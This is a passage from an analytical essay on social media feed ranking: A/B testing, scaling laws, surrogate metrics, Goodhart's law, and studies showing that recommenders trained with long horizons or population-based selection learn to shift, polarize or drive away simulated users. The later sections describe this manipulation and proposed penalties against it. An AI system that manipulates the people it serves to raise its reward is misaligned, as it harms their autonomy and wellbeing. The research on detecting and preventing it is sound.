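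Real advantages build up less evenly than this. At Netflix, by the estimate above, matrix factorization, an old and fairly simple method, already provides two thirds of what personalization adds to viewing. The current system's advantage over it is about 4.2%, equivalent to 27 gains of 0.15%. A feed's history probably looks similar, with a few early changes that made a great difference and many later ones that each added little. An engineer who looked only at this year's A/B tests would therefore badly underestimate what ranking does. Looking only at removal experiments would lead them to overestimate what the next model could do.

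### Growth from one year to the next

Companies often report yearly growth alongside experimental results, which makes the two easy to confuse. In October 2025 Meta reported that time spent on Instagram video was more than 30% higher than a year earlier. In July 2026 it said that total time on Instagram had grown by at least 10% in a year, mainly because of better recommendations, and that video time on Facebook had grown by 9%.

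A comparison between years has no control group. Meta gained users over the period, and total time rises with the number of users even if nobody stays longer. If the number of users grows by 5% and each spends 5% more time, the total grows by more than 10%. The apps also changed, creators uploaded more, and outside events drew people in. The football World Cup, for instance, began in June 2026 and would have led people to watch more video clips under any ranking system.

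Time per user is a better measure, since it removes the effect of a growing audience. Hutchinson reports that it reached a record on Instagram in the third quarter of 2026. But it still combines the effect of ranking with the effects of everything else that changed, including new features and the habits of the newest users.

Meta attributes much of the growth to ranking, and the experimental figures make this believable. Gains of 4% in each of four quarters would raise Reels time by 17% in a year. But Meta has reported a 4% gain for only one quarter, and that may not repeat. The yearly figures also don't add independent evidence of ranking's effect. If a launch raised time by 4% and time grew by 12% over the year, the 4% is probably part of the 12%.

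It would also be a mistake to blame ranking whenever time spent falls. If a rival app draws users away, time spent can fall even in a year when every ranking test succeeded. An A/B test would still measure ranking's contribution correctly, because competition affects both groups.

### Whether the gains run out

Research on *scaling laws* seems to count against the limit that Narayanan's view implies. A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to its size, the amount of training data or the computing power used to train it. On its July 2026 call, Meta said it had continuously trained a large model on recommendation data and observed "healthy scaling laws". If performance improves predictably with scale, a company can keep improving its models by spending more on them.

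What improves in these curves, however, is prediction.

| Work | What grows | What improves |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, at Meta | Model size and training data | Prediction loss on held-out clicks and film choices |
| Chen and colleagues, at Kuaishou | Number of parameters | Per-user AUC, averaged across users |
| Zhou and colleagues | Number of parameters | How often a shortlist contains the right video |

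None of these curves has time spent, visits or retention on its vertical axis. For their published curves, the Meta researchers trained models on a large public set of advertising clicks and on MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, rather than on data from Meta's own users.

At Kuaishou, the gains were roughly *log-linear*, meaning that each doubling of the model's size added about the same amount. Going from 516 million parameters to 995 million raised UniFormer's per-user AUC from 0.8531 to 0.8538 for predicting likes and from 0.8435 to 0.8448 for predicting follows. Both gains exceed the 0.05% relative improvement that the company considers highly significant. But another gain of the same size would take about a billion more parameters, and the one after that about two billion more. Ten such gains would require a model about a thousand times larger.

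UniFormer's curve was steeper than that of HyFormer, a competing design, and the gap grew with size. This suggests that a plateau sometimes comes from a particular design and not from the users. Engineers get less and less from enlarging one kind of model, and then improvement resumes with a new kind. The same thing can happen on a smaller scale, as when AgentX-Model's results in one setting stopped improving within days. Meta's sequence-ranking model for Reels, which contributed to the 4% gain, also does a different job from the old model, so its success is weak evidence of what enlarging the old one would have achieved.

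New designs don't reliably bring large gains, though. Chen and colleagues at Meta tried more than 40 changes across several kinds of recommender. The best improvement they list for a leading model on the film data raised the chance that its top ten included the user's next film from 35.7% to 36.0%. Some changes also gave different results at different scales. Telling a language model each film's genre made its recommendations worse when it had little training data and better when it had more, so a small test alone would have led an engineer to reject a useful idea. With a much smaller language model, the same information made performance far worse and the scaling law no longer fit.

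Extending a scaling law far beyond the data is risky for a more general reason. The formula the Meta researchers fit is

loss = a × Nᵇ × Dᶜ

where N is the size of the model, D is the amount of data, and b and c are negative. Under this formula the loss keeps falling towards zero as the model and data grow. If some responses depend on chance, such as a ringing doorbell, the loss can't reach zero, and the true curve must level off at some higher value.

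The published fits can't rule this out, because the largest models were only about ten times the size of the smallest. Suppose chance sets a floor of 0.40, and the total loss falls from 0.463 to 0.450 as training grows tenfold. A power law drawn through those two points would differ from the true curve by less than 0.1% anywhere between them. But it would predict a loss of 0.40 for a training run 14,000 times larger than the larger of the two, and an impossible loss below the floor for anything beyond that. An excellent fit over a tenfold range is good evidence about the next doubling or two, which is what the Meta researchers wanted it for, but poor evidence about where the loss levels off.

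#### From better predictions to more use

A company also needs to know how much better predictions raise engagement. Chen and colleagues at Meta estimate, as a rule of thumb, that a 0.1% reduction in loss typically raises a platform's main measures by more than 0.5%. By that rule, the Reels release that added 0.15% to sessions would have needed a loss reduction of at most 0.03%, which is also the improvement Instagram's engineers treat as significant.

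In the scaling curve from the earlier discussion of accuracy, a thousandfold increase in computing power lowered normalized entropy from about 0.51 to 0.48, which is around 60 successive reductions of 0.1%. Under the rule, each reduction raises engagement by 0.5%, so together they would raise it by about 35%, or 3% for each doubling of computing power. This is a rough calculation, since it applies a rule for small changes to a very large one and assumes that what worked on one system holds on others. By this estimate, a company that doubled its computing power every year and stayed on the curve would see engagement rise by only 3% a year from scale.

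The relationship could also weaken before prediction stops improving. The GEMs test, in which a much better shortlist added 0.13% to app time, suggests this might happen. Once a feed reliably offers something good enough, an even better choice may not lead people to spend more time on it, because work and tiredness limit how long they can stay.

The length of the day also limits how far time spent can grow. Someone who now watches Reels for an hour a day would reach 16 hours a day after about 18 years of 4% quarterly gains. Growth has to slow long before that, however accurate the model becomes. Visits and likes have no obvious ceiling, so a company could keep reporting gains in them after time spent had stopped rising.

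The evidence so far fits slowly diminishing returns better than either a plateau or a runaway improvement. Launches in one quarter of 2026 still added several percent to time spent on Instagram Reels, so ranking could still be improved there. But Meta's largest single release for Reels up to July 2026 had changed sessions by less than a fifth of a percent, and the Kuaishou models needed far longer histories or new architectures for gains of similar size. Each improvement in predicting the next response appears to increase use a little and to take more effort than the last, so Russell's more intelligent algorithm would have to find a way of influencing people that these systems have not found.

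## What fast scores leave out

A platform can count time spent, visits and likes within days. Feeds may therefore have escaped the slow-feedback bottleneck only because platforms optimize them for outcomes that are quick to measure. The evidence mostly supports this view. Platforms can now often predict from a short test whether a change will keep people coming back, but they still can't effectively select changes that leave people satisfied or better off.

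### Why slow goals give weak signals

Suppose someone looks at 100 ranked items a day for six months and then stops using the app. The platform has about 18,000 responses to individual items but only one record of whether the person stayed, and it can't tell from that record which of its 18,000 choices mattered. A billion users would provide a billion such records, which is plenty for comparing two versions of a feed but a poor way to train a model to choose the next post.

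Retention, meaning whether people keep using a product, also responds slowly to changes in ranking. On social media, the effect on daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size, as Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues report in *Evaluating for the Long Term* (2026), which draws on a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. If the effect grows along an exponential curve, a seven-day test captures only 15% of it. Detecting the effect after seven days takes about 45 times as many users as detecting it at full size.

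A platform has to ask people whether they are satisfied, and most ranking changes are too small to alter their answers. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects results from an earlier industry workshop and from leaked documents. Facebook's switch to "meaningful social interactions" was a very large change, but in a 2018 test it increased the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by only 0.5%. Its effects on other measures, such as satisfaction with News Feed, were barely significant or not significant.

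Effects on wellbeing are even harder to detect, because ranking changes typically move broad measures of it by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. By the sample-size formula used earlier, a test needs 6,400 people in each group to detect an effect of 0.05 and 160,000 to detect an effect of 0.01, all of whom must answer a survey. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about the 2018 change and found no difference in wellbeing between people with the new ranking and a group that had kept the old one for six months. If the two groups were equally large, the survey could have detected a difference of about 0.02 standard deviations.

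That result puts an upper bound on how much one change to the formula affected the average user. It doesn't measure the effect of Facebook as a whole, because both groups still used it. Wellbeing also depends on sleep, money, work and family, which can easily hide the effect of a feed. Platforms have had more success with narrower goals. When Instagram hid like counts, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2%, though general wellbeing didn't change.

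### Impulses and considered preferences

Even with unlimited feedback on what people do, a platform could misjudge what they want. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare the platform to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude the guest wants more, when the guest is hoping somebody will take the bowl away.

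Kleinberg and colleagues model a user as having an impulsive "system 1" and a considered "system 2", and they treat only system 2's preferences as what the user really wants. After each item, impulse carries the user straight on to the next with probability p, which they call the content's *moreishness*. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to stay.

System 2 has a limited interest in the session, which continues after each item with probability q. While it lasts, an item is worth v on average, and the user gives up something worth W by not spending the time elsewhere. This phase lasts 1/(1−q) items on average. Once the interest has gone, impulse keeps the user watching for another p/(1−p) items on average, which give them nothing and still cost W each. Adding the two phases together gives

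session length = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

value to the user = (v − W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p)

If the expected value is negative, the user doesn't open the app. The next table shows what happens as a platform makes its content more moreish, with q = 0.9, v = 1.5 and W = 1.

| Moreishness (p) | Items watched per session | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
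| 0.833 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

An A/B test that measured session length would favour every step up to 15 items, where the user is no better off than without the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximizing engagement always leads to this point when moreishness is all that changes. Retention doesn't fall beforehand, because the user keeps coming back until visits make them worse off, then quits abruptly. Real users differ, so a company would probably lose them gradually rather than all at once.

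Longer sessions can also be a good sign. If the platform instead found content that held the user's considered interest for 13 items, with no moreishness, a session would be worth 6.5. Because a 13-item session can be worth either 6.5 or 2, the platform can't determine a session's value from its length.

Some moreish content is also more enjoyable. Suppose each item's value rises with moreishness, so that v = 1.5 + 0.4p. More engagement then helps the user at first but later hurts them. The value of a session rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls to zero by about p = 0.9, where the session is longest at almost 19 items.

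The platform in this model tries to make users as well off as possible. It fails because it treats the time they spend as evidence of what they value, so removing the advertising wouldn't solve the problem. This conclusion depends on ignoring impulsive preferences. Someone who thinks an evening of silly videos needs no justification would count some of the extra items as a benefit.

#### Training the feed

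A user who knows about this problem could try to train the feed by ignoring whatever tempts them. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) calculates how much foresight this takes. In the model, a user decides deliberately whether to open an item, but impulse determines how long they stay. The algorithm tries to maximize total viewing time and learns about the user from what they open.

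Suppose someone spends ten minutes on celebrity gossip whenever they open it and four minutes on a language lesson, but gets more out of the lessons. If they open everything, the algorithm does best by showing gossip. Lessons become the better choice for the algorithm only if the person opens less than 40% of the gossip, because 40% of ten minutes is four minutes. Each time they skip gossip, they lose a little enjoyment now in exchange for better recommendations later.

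Shirali proves that people who plan further ahead than a critical horizon can steer the algorithm, while those who don't end up following its objective instead of their own. The horizon can be long, partly because other users prefer gossip and the algorithm has to distinguish between the two groups. But a signal that takes a little extra effort, such as a click that brings no direct benefit, can shorten it substantially. The model assumes an algorithm that responds perfectly to users' strategies, which real feeds only approximate.

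Many apps have buttons for hiding posts or asking for less of something, but Cunningham and colleagues found that at most a few percent of users use them. These rare clicks are still useful. In 2022 Facebook used them to predict which posts people would dislike and included the prediction in its ranking. Scores on a survey asking whether posts were worth users' time rose by 3.3%, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8% to 10%.

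### What Twitter users said they wanted

Smitha Milli and colleagues compared what Twitter's ranking selected with what people said they wanted to see. Over about two weeks in February 2023, 806 American users let a browser extension collect the first ten tweets in their ranked feed and the first ten they would have seen in chronological order. They then answered questions about tweets from both feeds, shown in random order. Some took part more than once, making 1,730 sessions in total. The researchers preregistered their analysis and did not need Twitter's help.

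Ranking made the feed more divisive. Among political tweets, 62% of those in the ranked feed expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed. Hostility to the author's political opponents appeared in 46% of the ranked tweets and 38% of the chronological ones. Reading the ranked tweets left people feeling worse about the other side, by 0.17 standard deviations. About 16% of the political tweets in the ranked feed came from the reader's opponents, compared with 11% in the chronological feed, so the ranked feed wasn't a filter bubble.

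The researchers also asked people whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Ranked tweets scored higher overall, but only by 0.06 standard deviations. If the answers followed a bell curve, a random ranked tweet would score higher than a random chronological one 51.7% of the time. Ranked political tweets scored 0.18 standard deviations lower than chronological ones, so a random ranked one would score higher 45% of the time.

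According to Cunningham and colleagues, Twitter had kept some users on a chronological feed since 2016, and they saw about 38% fewer tweets a day than users with the ranked feed. Ranking therefore increased the number of tweets people saw by about 61%, but it hardly increased how much they wanted to see each one.

Ranking by people's answers instead would have had its own drawbacks. When the researchers reordered each person's 20 or so tweets this way, there was less anger and hostility, but mostly because tweets from the other side disappeared, along with their attacks on the reader's own side. The reader's allies were as hostile to their opponents as before.

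The study covered only the first ten tweets in each feed, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Americans in general. It also measured reactions to individual tweets, so it can't show how people would feel after months with either feed.

### Mosseri's claim about satisfaction

Mosseri, Instagram's head, reached a very different conclusion. Constantin reports that in the Australian briefing where he described the fall in engagement without ranking, he also warned that satisfaction scores "fall off a cliff". Schoon (2026), in *Instagram chief thinks a chronological feed is 'much worse'*, quotes him as saying that "the average user experience gets much worse". Neither quotation includes a number, and a satisfaction score means little without knowing what question was asked and who answered it.

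Both findings could be true, because Milli and colleagues asked about individual tweets, while a satisfaction score usually covers an app as a whole. Someone might not mind any of ten posts from shops and magazines, yet be annoyed to find they had missed their sister's wedding photos. A comparison of the first ten posts wouldn't detect this, because people can't rate a post they never saw.

Twitter and Instagram also carry different content. Twitter's ranked feed did worse on political tweets but slightly better overall, so an app with more holiday photos and less politics might gain more from ranking. Ranking may also have made Instagram's chronological feed unusually bad. Constantin points out that professional accounts post so often because the ranked feed rewarded them for it, and they won't stop as soon as a user switches ranking off.

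A sharp drop in satisfaction would be unusual, given how little it moved after Facebook's 2018 change, but removing ranking goes much further than adjusting a formula. A platform could settle the question by randomly assigning people to a ranked or chronological feed for several months and asking them about both individual posts and the whole app. It would also have to survey those who quit, because if the least satisfied people left and stopped answering, the chronological feed would look better than it was.

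### Bringing slow goals into fast loops

Platforms can turn surveys into a fast score by predicting the answers. A platform asks a small random sample of people whether a post was worth their time and trains a model on their answers. The model then predicts how each user would answer about each candidate post, and the platform adds that prediction to the scoring formula alongside predicted likes and comments. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe were already using surveys like this.

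The predictions are weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers. In the bell-curve model used earlier, choosing the top post out of 1,000 at that correlation applies about 2 bits of selection, which means about a quarter of the pool would have earned an equally good answer. A correlation of 0.6 would give 5.3 bits. The predictions may correlate somewhat better with what people think, since people's answers are noisy measures of it.

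Answers also depend on the wording. Several platforms found large differences between asking whether a post made the user angry and asking whether it would make people angry. A question asked right after a video is still a fast measure, so it can detect regret that comes within a minute but not whether a year of such videos was worth the time. Stray and Hadfield (2023), in *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement*, describe a slower alternative they developed with Meta employees, in which Facebook's ranking responds to volunteers' feedback over several months.

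Engineers can deal with the delay by keeping a holdout group on the old version for months or years. The main disadvantages are that the people in the group get an inferior product and that engineers have to maintain the old version. A holdout that measures many changes together also can't show which ones helped, so it is much better for checking a fast measure than for replacing it.

#### The surrogate index

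The economist Susan Athey and colleagues developed the *surrogate index*, a prediction of a long-term outcome from several short-term ones, to estimate long-term effects without waiting for them. An analyst uses historical data to learn how, for example, a week of visits, clicks and comments predicts whether someone will be active six months later. The analyst then runs a short A/B test, calculates the prediction for each user and compares the average prediction in the two groups.

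Suppose that in past data, 90% of people who visited on at least five days in a week were active six months later, compared with 50% of everyone else. If a new feed moves 1% of all users from the less active group to the more active one, the index predicts that the share of users active six months later will rise by 0.4 percentage points.

The key assumption is *surrogacy*, which *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) states as the requirement that the treatment provide no further information about the long-term outcome once the short-term outcomes and the user's earlier characteristics are known. In the example, two similar people who both visited on five days must have the same chance of staying, whichever feed they had. The method also assumes *comparability*, meaning the link between short-term and long-term outcomes is the same in the historical data as in the new experiment.

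Surrogacy fails if the new feed gets extra visits by sending an alarming notification every morning. People who came only because of the notification may be no more likely to stay than before, or less likely if it annoys them. The prediction of 0.4 points would then be wrong, even though it correctly described everyone in the historical data.

A fast score can fail to predict retention because of differences between people that the platform doesn't observe. People with a lot of free time visit often this week and are still visiting in six months, but a feed that attracts an extra visit doesn't give anyone more free time. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that ignoring such factors exaggerates estimates of long-term effects, and can even produce a *surrogate paradox*, in which short-term engagement rises while retention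 falls. A permanent change to ranking causes another problem, because it continues to affect people after the short test ends.

Platforms can avoid some of these biases by learning the index from past experiments rather than ordinary user histories. But this requires at least as many long experiments as the index has components, and few platforms have that many. Sigerson and colleagues report that practitioners often struggle to do better than using the short-term effect on the outcome they care about, such as the first week's change in daily users.

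### When short and long tests disagree

When Google studied the ads on its search pages, it found that showing more ads can raise revenue at first, but people who keep seeing poor ads learn to ignore them. If extra ads raised revenue by 5% immediately and users then became 8% less likely to click, revenue would end up 3.4% below where it started.

Slower changes in behaviour were difficult to measure because the immediate effect of showing more ads can hide them, and that effect varies with the season and with other changes to the system. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes two solutions. One is to show both groups the same ads once the A/B test ends. Any remaining difference in clicks must come from what people learned during the test.

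The other solution lets researchers track users' learning as it happens. Each day, Google showed the new version to a new random group for that day only, and compared this group with people who had seen it all along. Both groups saw the same version that day, so the difference between them showed the effect of longer exposure. Across ten changes to the ads system, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve.

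Google then cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, are more cautious about the internet in general, where they expect fewer ads to have a neutral or even positive long-term effect on business. Each study usually took about three months, so Google had to build its model from what the researchers called "extremely small data".

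Changes to the quality of content have produced similar conflicts. The examples below come from the two workshop papers.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality terms from ranking, including those against clickbait | About 0.4% more posts seen after one month | Lower overall activity after two years |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher than in the holdout group after three months |
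| Bing deliberately made its search results less relevant | More effort spent refining searches | People came back less often |

Most experiments don't reverse like this. At Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of 200 tests. Microsoft once looked for an experiment whose significant result later became significant in the opposite direction, and couldn't find one. Sigerson and colleagues also think published work exaggerates the problem, because reversals make better stories. For retention, the direction of a fast measure is usually right, so platforms have partly escaped the bottleneck.

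This is only partly reassuring. Two months is short compared with the two-year Facebook holdout, and companies tend to stop experiments with very large effects early, so the long ones are not a typical sample. These comparisons also check short-term use only against long-term use. In the two-preference example, the user watches more at every step and keeps coming back while the value of a visit falls from 5 to 0, so the change would pass every test based on use.

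### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, proposed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people try to use it for control. Goodhart's law applies to any proxy. A proxy may predict a goal well under the conditions where the relationship was observed. Pushing the proxy up changes those conditions and weakens the relationship, often because some ways of raising the proxy don't raise the goal.

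Goodhart's law in the strict sense requires a relationship that held before and weakened because someone acted on it. A proxy can be imperfect without this happening. If scores and responses have a correlation of 0.3, the top-scoring post will usually get a weaker response than its score suggests, even though the correlation hasn't changed.

A participant in the workshop on long-term evaluation gave an example. Activity on day 7 of an experiment might predict activity on day 60, so a team tries to raise day-7 activity by sending a notification every seven days. Day-7 activity rises, but it is no longer a sign that people have found a reason to stay. Similarly, clicks on YouTube became a worse guide to what viewers wanted once uploaders competed for them with misleading thumbnails.

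Google's ads are another example. Revenue this week normally predicts revenue next year, but when Google raises it by adding poor ads, people learn to ignore ads. The Facebook holdout is probably an example too. More activity in the first month usually means more later, but clickbait increased early activity without increasing later activity. The two-preference model shows how the law could work in theory. In the model, longer sessions mean happier users until the platform starts lengthening them through moreishness.

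The Twitter audit shows a gap between engagement and what people said they wanted, but not how closely the two matched before Twitter began ranking by engagement. Engagement may always have been a poor guide to which political tweets people wanted, so the audit is not enough to establish a case. The tiny effects on wellbeing aren't a case either, since nobody has shown that engagement predicted wellbeing in the first place.

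Goodhart's law applies to the remedies as well. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) points out that both assumptions behind the surrogate index require the relationship between short-term and long-term outcomes to stay the same, which can't be relied on under Goodhart's law. Once a company uses an index to decide what to launch, its engineers have a reason to look for changes that raise the index, including some that do nothing for retention. The company can identify those changes only by running more long experiments, which are as slow as before.

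## Whether the loop changes the people who score it

The calculations so far have mostly treated people's tastes as fixed, so that a feed could raise its score only by predicting them better. But a feed could also do so by changing those tastes. Russell's argument that feeds push people towards extremes depends on three claims: that what a feed shows people changes them, that the platform's methods reward a system for changing them, and that a deployed system has learned to do it.

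These claims need different kinds of evidence. An experiment on users can show that exposure changes people, even if the system was never rewarded for changing them. A simulation can show that a training method rewards manipulation, but not that manipulation happens on a real platform.

### What training rewards

Suppose someone watches a video about a chess tournament, takes up the game and watches 40 more chess videos that month. A model trained to predict the next response learns from the first showing only that this person watched that video. The 40 later views are separate training examples, and the training doesn't credit the first video with causing them. The model therefore gets no direct reward for turning someone into a chess fan, and it would have shown a cat video instead if it had predicted a slightly better response to that.

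Such a model can still change people by accident. For example, it may keep showing chess videos to someone whose interest grows with each one. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out that a system with no incentive to change people's preferences doesn't necessarily have an incentive to preserve them.

Long-horizon training does reward preference shift. It maximizes a sum of the form

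r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the user's next response, r₂ is the one after it, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later responses count. In the earlier invented example, a user clicked on 5% of posts, and the feed could turn them into someone who clicked on 9% by first showing 100 posts that they clicked on only 4% of the time. If γ is 0, only the next response counts and the shift is never worthwhile. The shift breaks even when γ is about 0.984, which makes a click 100 posts from now worth a fifth of a click today. At 0.99, the sum is about 17% higher with the shift than without it.

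The same training also rewards changes that people would welcome and discourages clickbait that drives them away. It favours any change that raises later responses, whether or not it benefits the user.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, use "user tampering" to mean changing a user's opinions in order to get more engagement later. They define it by comparing the real system with one trained the same way in an imagined world where recommendations have no effect on what users later want. If the two systems would ever make different recommendations, the real one is exploiting its influence over the user.

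Kasirzadeh and Evans tested this on simulated users who each received 30 political articles from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. A "strong left" user, for instance, began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the others. Drawing on studies in which exposure to opposing views made people more polarized, they assumed that each article from the opposing side made users more likely to click on their own side's articles afterwards, up to a 75% chance.

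The system learned by Q-learning, a method that estimates the total future reward from each choice. It used roughly the first quarter of the articles to learn what left-wing users liked. The next quarter were mostly right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked on, and the rest were left-wing. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It gave centrists what they already liked, because its recommendations couldn't polarize them. The system also used this strategy on types of user it had not been trained on.

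The tampering may not have increased the reward much. A simple rule that picked sources at random for ten articles, then stuck with the one with the best click rate, got a similar reward. That rule would also show partisans about three opposing articles by chance, so it got some of the benefit of polarizing them. Even so, the learning system settled on heavier tampering each time the researchers retrained it. A company could therefore end up with a feed that polarizes people without gaining much engagement.

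### Short-sighted models that compete

Krueger and colleagues found that making every model short-sighted can fail to remove the incentive if another process selects among the models. They used *population-based training*, which trains many models at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each model learns only from its immediate results, but the copying forms an outer loop that favours whichever models are doing well.

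Two very simple tests check whether a learning method stays short-sighted. In one, a model plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move and receives these rewards.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round and costs a full point in the next. A model that always defects averages −0.5 a round, while one that always cooperates averages 0. A short-sighted model should defect. Cooperation here represents what the designers want to prevent, which is giving up reward now to change the conditions the model will face later.

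Models trained on their own defected. Under population-based training they often cooperated, especially when the population was large and copying was frequent. When the outer loop compares scores, a model that happens to cooperate most of the time is usually benefiting from its earlier cooperation, so it scores higher than the defectors and the outer loop copies it.

In the other test, the model predicts two random numbers that average zero. The best prediction for the current round is zero for both, but if the model predicts more than 0.5 for the first number, the second becomes perfectly predictable in the next round. If both numbers have a variance of 1, predicting zero for both gives an expected squared error of 2 a round, while always predicting just over 0.5 for the first gives about 1.25. Ordinary training pulls the prediction back to zero because a wrong guess never helps in the current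 round, but models trained with the outer loop often learned to predict more than 0.5.

This can also happen without an outer loop. In the prisoner's dilemma, Krueger and colleagues also tried a short-sighted version of Q-learning with no population, and in three of five runs it kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. Its current move usually matched its last one, so it wrongly credited its current cooperation with rewards that came from cooperating earlier.

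#### The simulated news feed

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender with several types of user. Whenever it put a topic at the top for one type of user, that type became more interested in it. Users also came back more often if they liked the top article and less often if they didn't. The recommender could therefore make its predictions easier by changing people's interests or by driving away those who were hard to predict.

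They ran 20 trials with a population of 20 models and 20 matching trials with models trained alone. The population became accurate sooner, but the mix of users also changed faster, and users' interests changed both faster and further. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. The extra accuracy doesn't explain all of the extra change, because among models more than 60% accurate, those from the population changed users more than equally accurate models trained alone. Below 60% they changed users less, so only fairly accurate models seem to have exploited their ability to change users.

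The researchers also tried *context swapping*, which keeps moving the models between copies of the environment. A model that works to change its users then leaves the benefit to a rival. Swapping nearly eliminated the problem in the two simple tests, although models still cooperated up to 20% of the time in one setting with a small population. It didn't work in the simulated news feed.

### A/B testing as an outer loop

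A/B testing has the main features of this outer loop because it selects among competing versions of a feed. Each person normally sees the same version for the whole test, so if a version changes its users in the first week in ways that make them engage more, its score rises in the second.

Suppose the user in the earlier example sees 100 posts a day for two weeks. An ordinary feed gets 70 clicks. A version that happens to spend the first day on the preference shift gets 4 clicks that day and 117 over the other 13, for a total of 121. This version gets more clicks than the ordinary feed during the test as long as the shift takes fewer than 1,120 posts, or about 11 days. If the shift took three weeks, the version would look worse than the ordinary feed and the company would discard it.

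A/B testing can reward preference shift, but it is a haphazard search for ways to change people and is much slower than population-based training. The simulated news feed copied its best models every ten steps, whereas engineers running two-week tests get about 26 rounds a year. Population-based training also copies a model's exact parameters. A company usually keeps training a new design after launching it, so a tendency to change users will last only if the design or the scoring formula keeps producing it. A version can also win an A/B test by predicting better, which may account for most wins.

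Longer tests give a version more time to change its users and score higher as a result, so the experiments platforms use to check retention would also favour a feed that slowly made its users more dependent on it. Google's method of giving a new version to a different random group each day is a little like context swapping, because no group stays long enough for a change in its habits to affect the result. But a company that judged its feeds only this way would not notice if a feed slowly drove people away.

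Google's advertising studies describe a real case of a company selecting a system partly for how it changed users. However, people made that choice deliberately, and users probably benefited from seeing fewer ads.

### Estimating preference shifts before launch

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes that companies predict how a new recommender would change its users before launching it. A model first learns how users' preferences tend to develop from past recommendations and choices. Engineers then run the new recommender on simulated users based on that model and see how their preferences change.

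It is harder to decide which changes are bad. Carroll and colleagues avoid having to define a bad change by choosing two reference points that they trust not to be too harmful and penalizing a recommender for moving the user's preferences far from either. One is the user's initial preferences, and the other is how those preferences would have developed under random recommendations, which they use to approximate life without a recommender.

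They tested the method on simulated users whose preferences were directions on a circle. Users with preferences in some directions chose less randomly, which made them easier to satisfy. A long-horizon recommender moved users' preferences away from where they started and into one small region. A short-sighted one did the same to a lesser degree.

The next table shows how the items users chose score against three sets of preferences: those the users had at the time, those they started with, and those they would have had under random recommendations.

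| Recommender | Preferences at the time (engagement) | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by giving people items that had no value by their initial preferences. The penalty largely corrected this, but it also cut engagement by 30%, to less than the ordinary short-sighted recommender achieved. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight. Companies that launch new models for gains of a few tenths of a percent are unlikely to accept it voluntarily.

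The method also worked when it had to learn from recorded choices how users changed, without access to the simulation's true rules. It ranked the recommenders correctly but underestimated how much worse the unpenalized one was. The long-horizon recommender's actual combined score was 6.33 without the penalty and 16.05 with it, while the method's estimates were 8.91 and 14.87.

Hal Ashton and Matija Franklin of University College London object to using random recommendations as the standard for natural change. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022), they argue that people often want their tastes to change. One of them, for example, dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. A recommender that gradually brought this about would be penalized for a change the user wanted, while one that kept someone attached to a guilty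 pleasure might not be.

They propose instead to find out people's *meta-preferences* (their preferences about their own preferences) and to ask for consent before changing anything. They concede that a system could then try to change the meta-preferences too. A company would also struggle to ask for consent to a change it couldn't predict, so the proposal needs something like the forecasts Carroll and colleagues are trying to make.

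#### From simulations to deployed feeds

All of these results about incentives come from simulated users, which the researchers designed so that recommendations could change them. Carroll and colleagues also chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive, and they acknowledge that real settings may differ. The simulations show that some common training methods can reward preference shift, but not how often real feeds cause it. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured the extent of manipulative influence in practice.

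YouTube has used REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm, in its recommender, and Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that Facebook has also adopted reinforcement learning. But a platform's logs alone may not show whether its recommender has learned to change people. Ashton and Franklin note that if someone's clicks become easier to predict, the system may have learned about the person, the person may have changed, or the system may have taught them to behave in a way that serves its objective.

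A platform could separate these possibilities by randomly giving some users a short-sighted feed and others a long-horizon one for several months, then showing both groups the same posts. Any difference in how the groups responded would have to come from changes in the people. To show that the long-horizon system had learned to cause those changes, researchers would need further evidence, such as a pattern of showing posts that did badly at first but made users respond more later.

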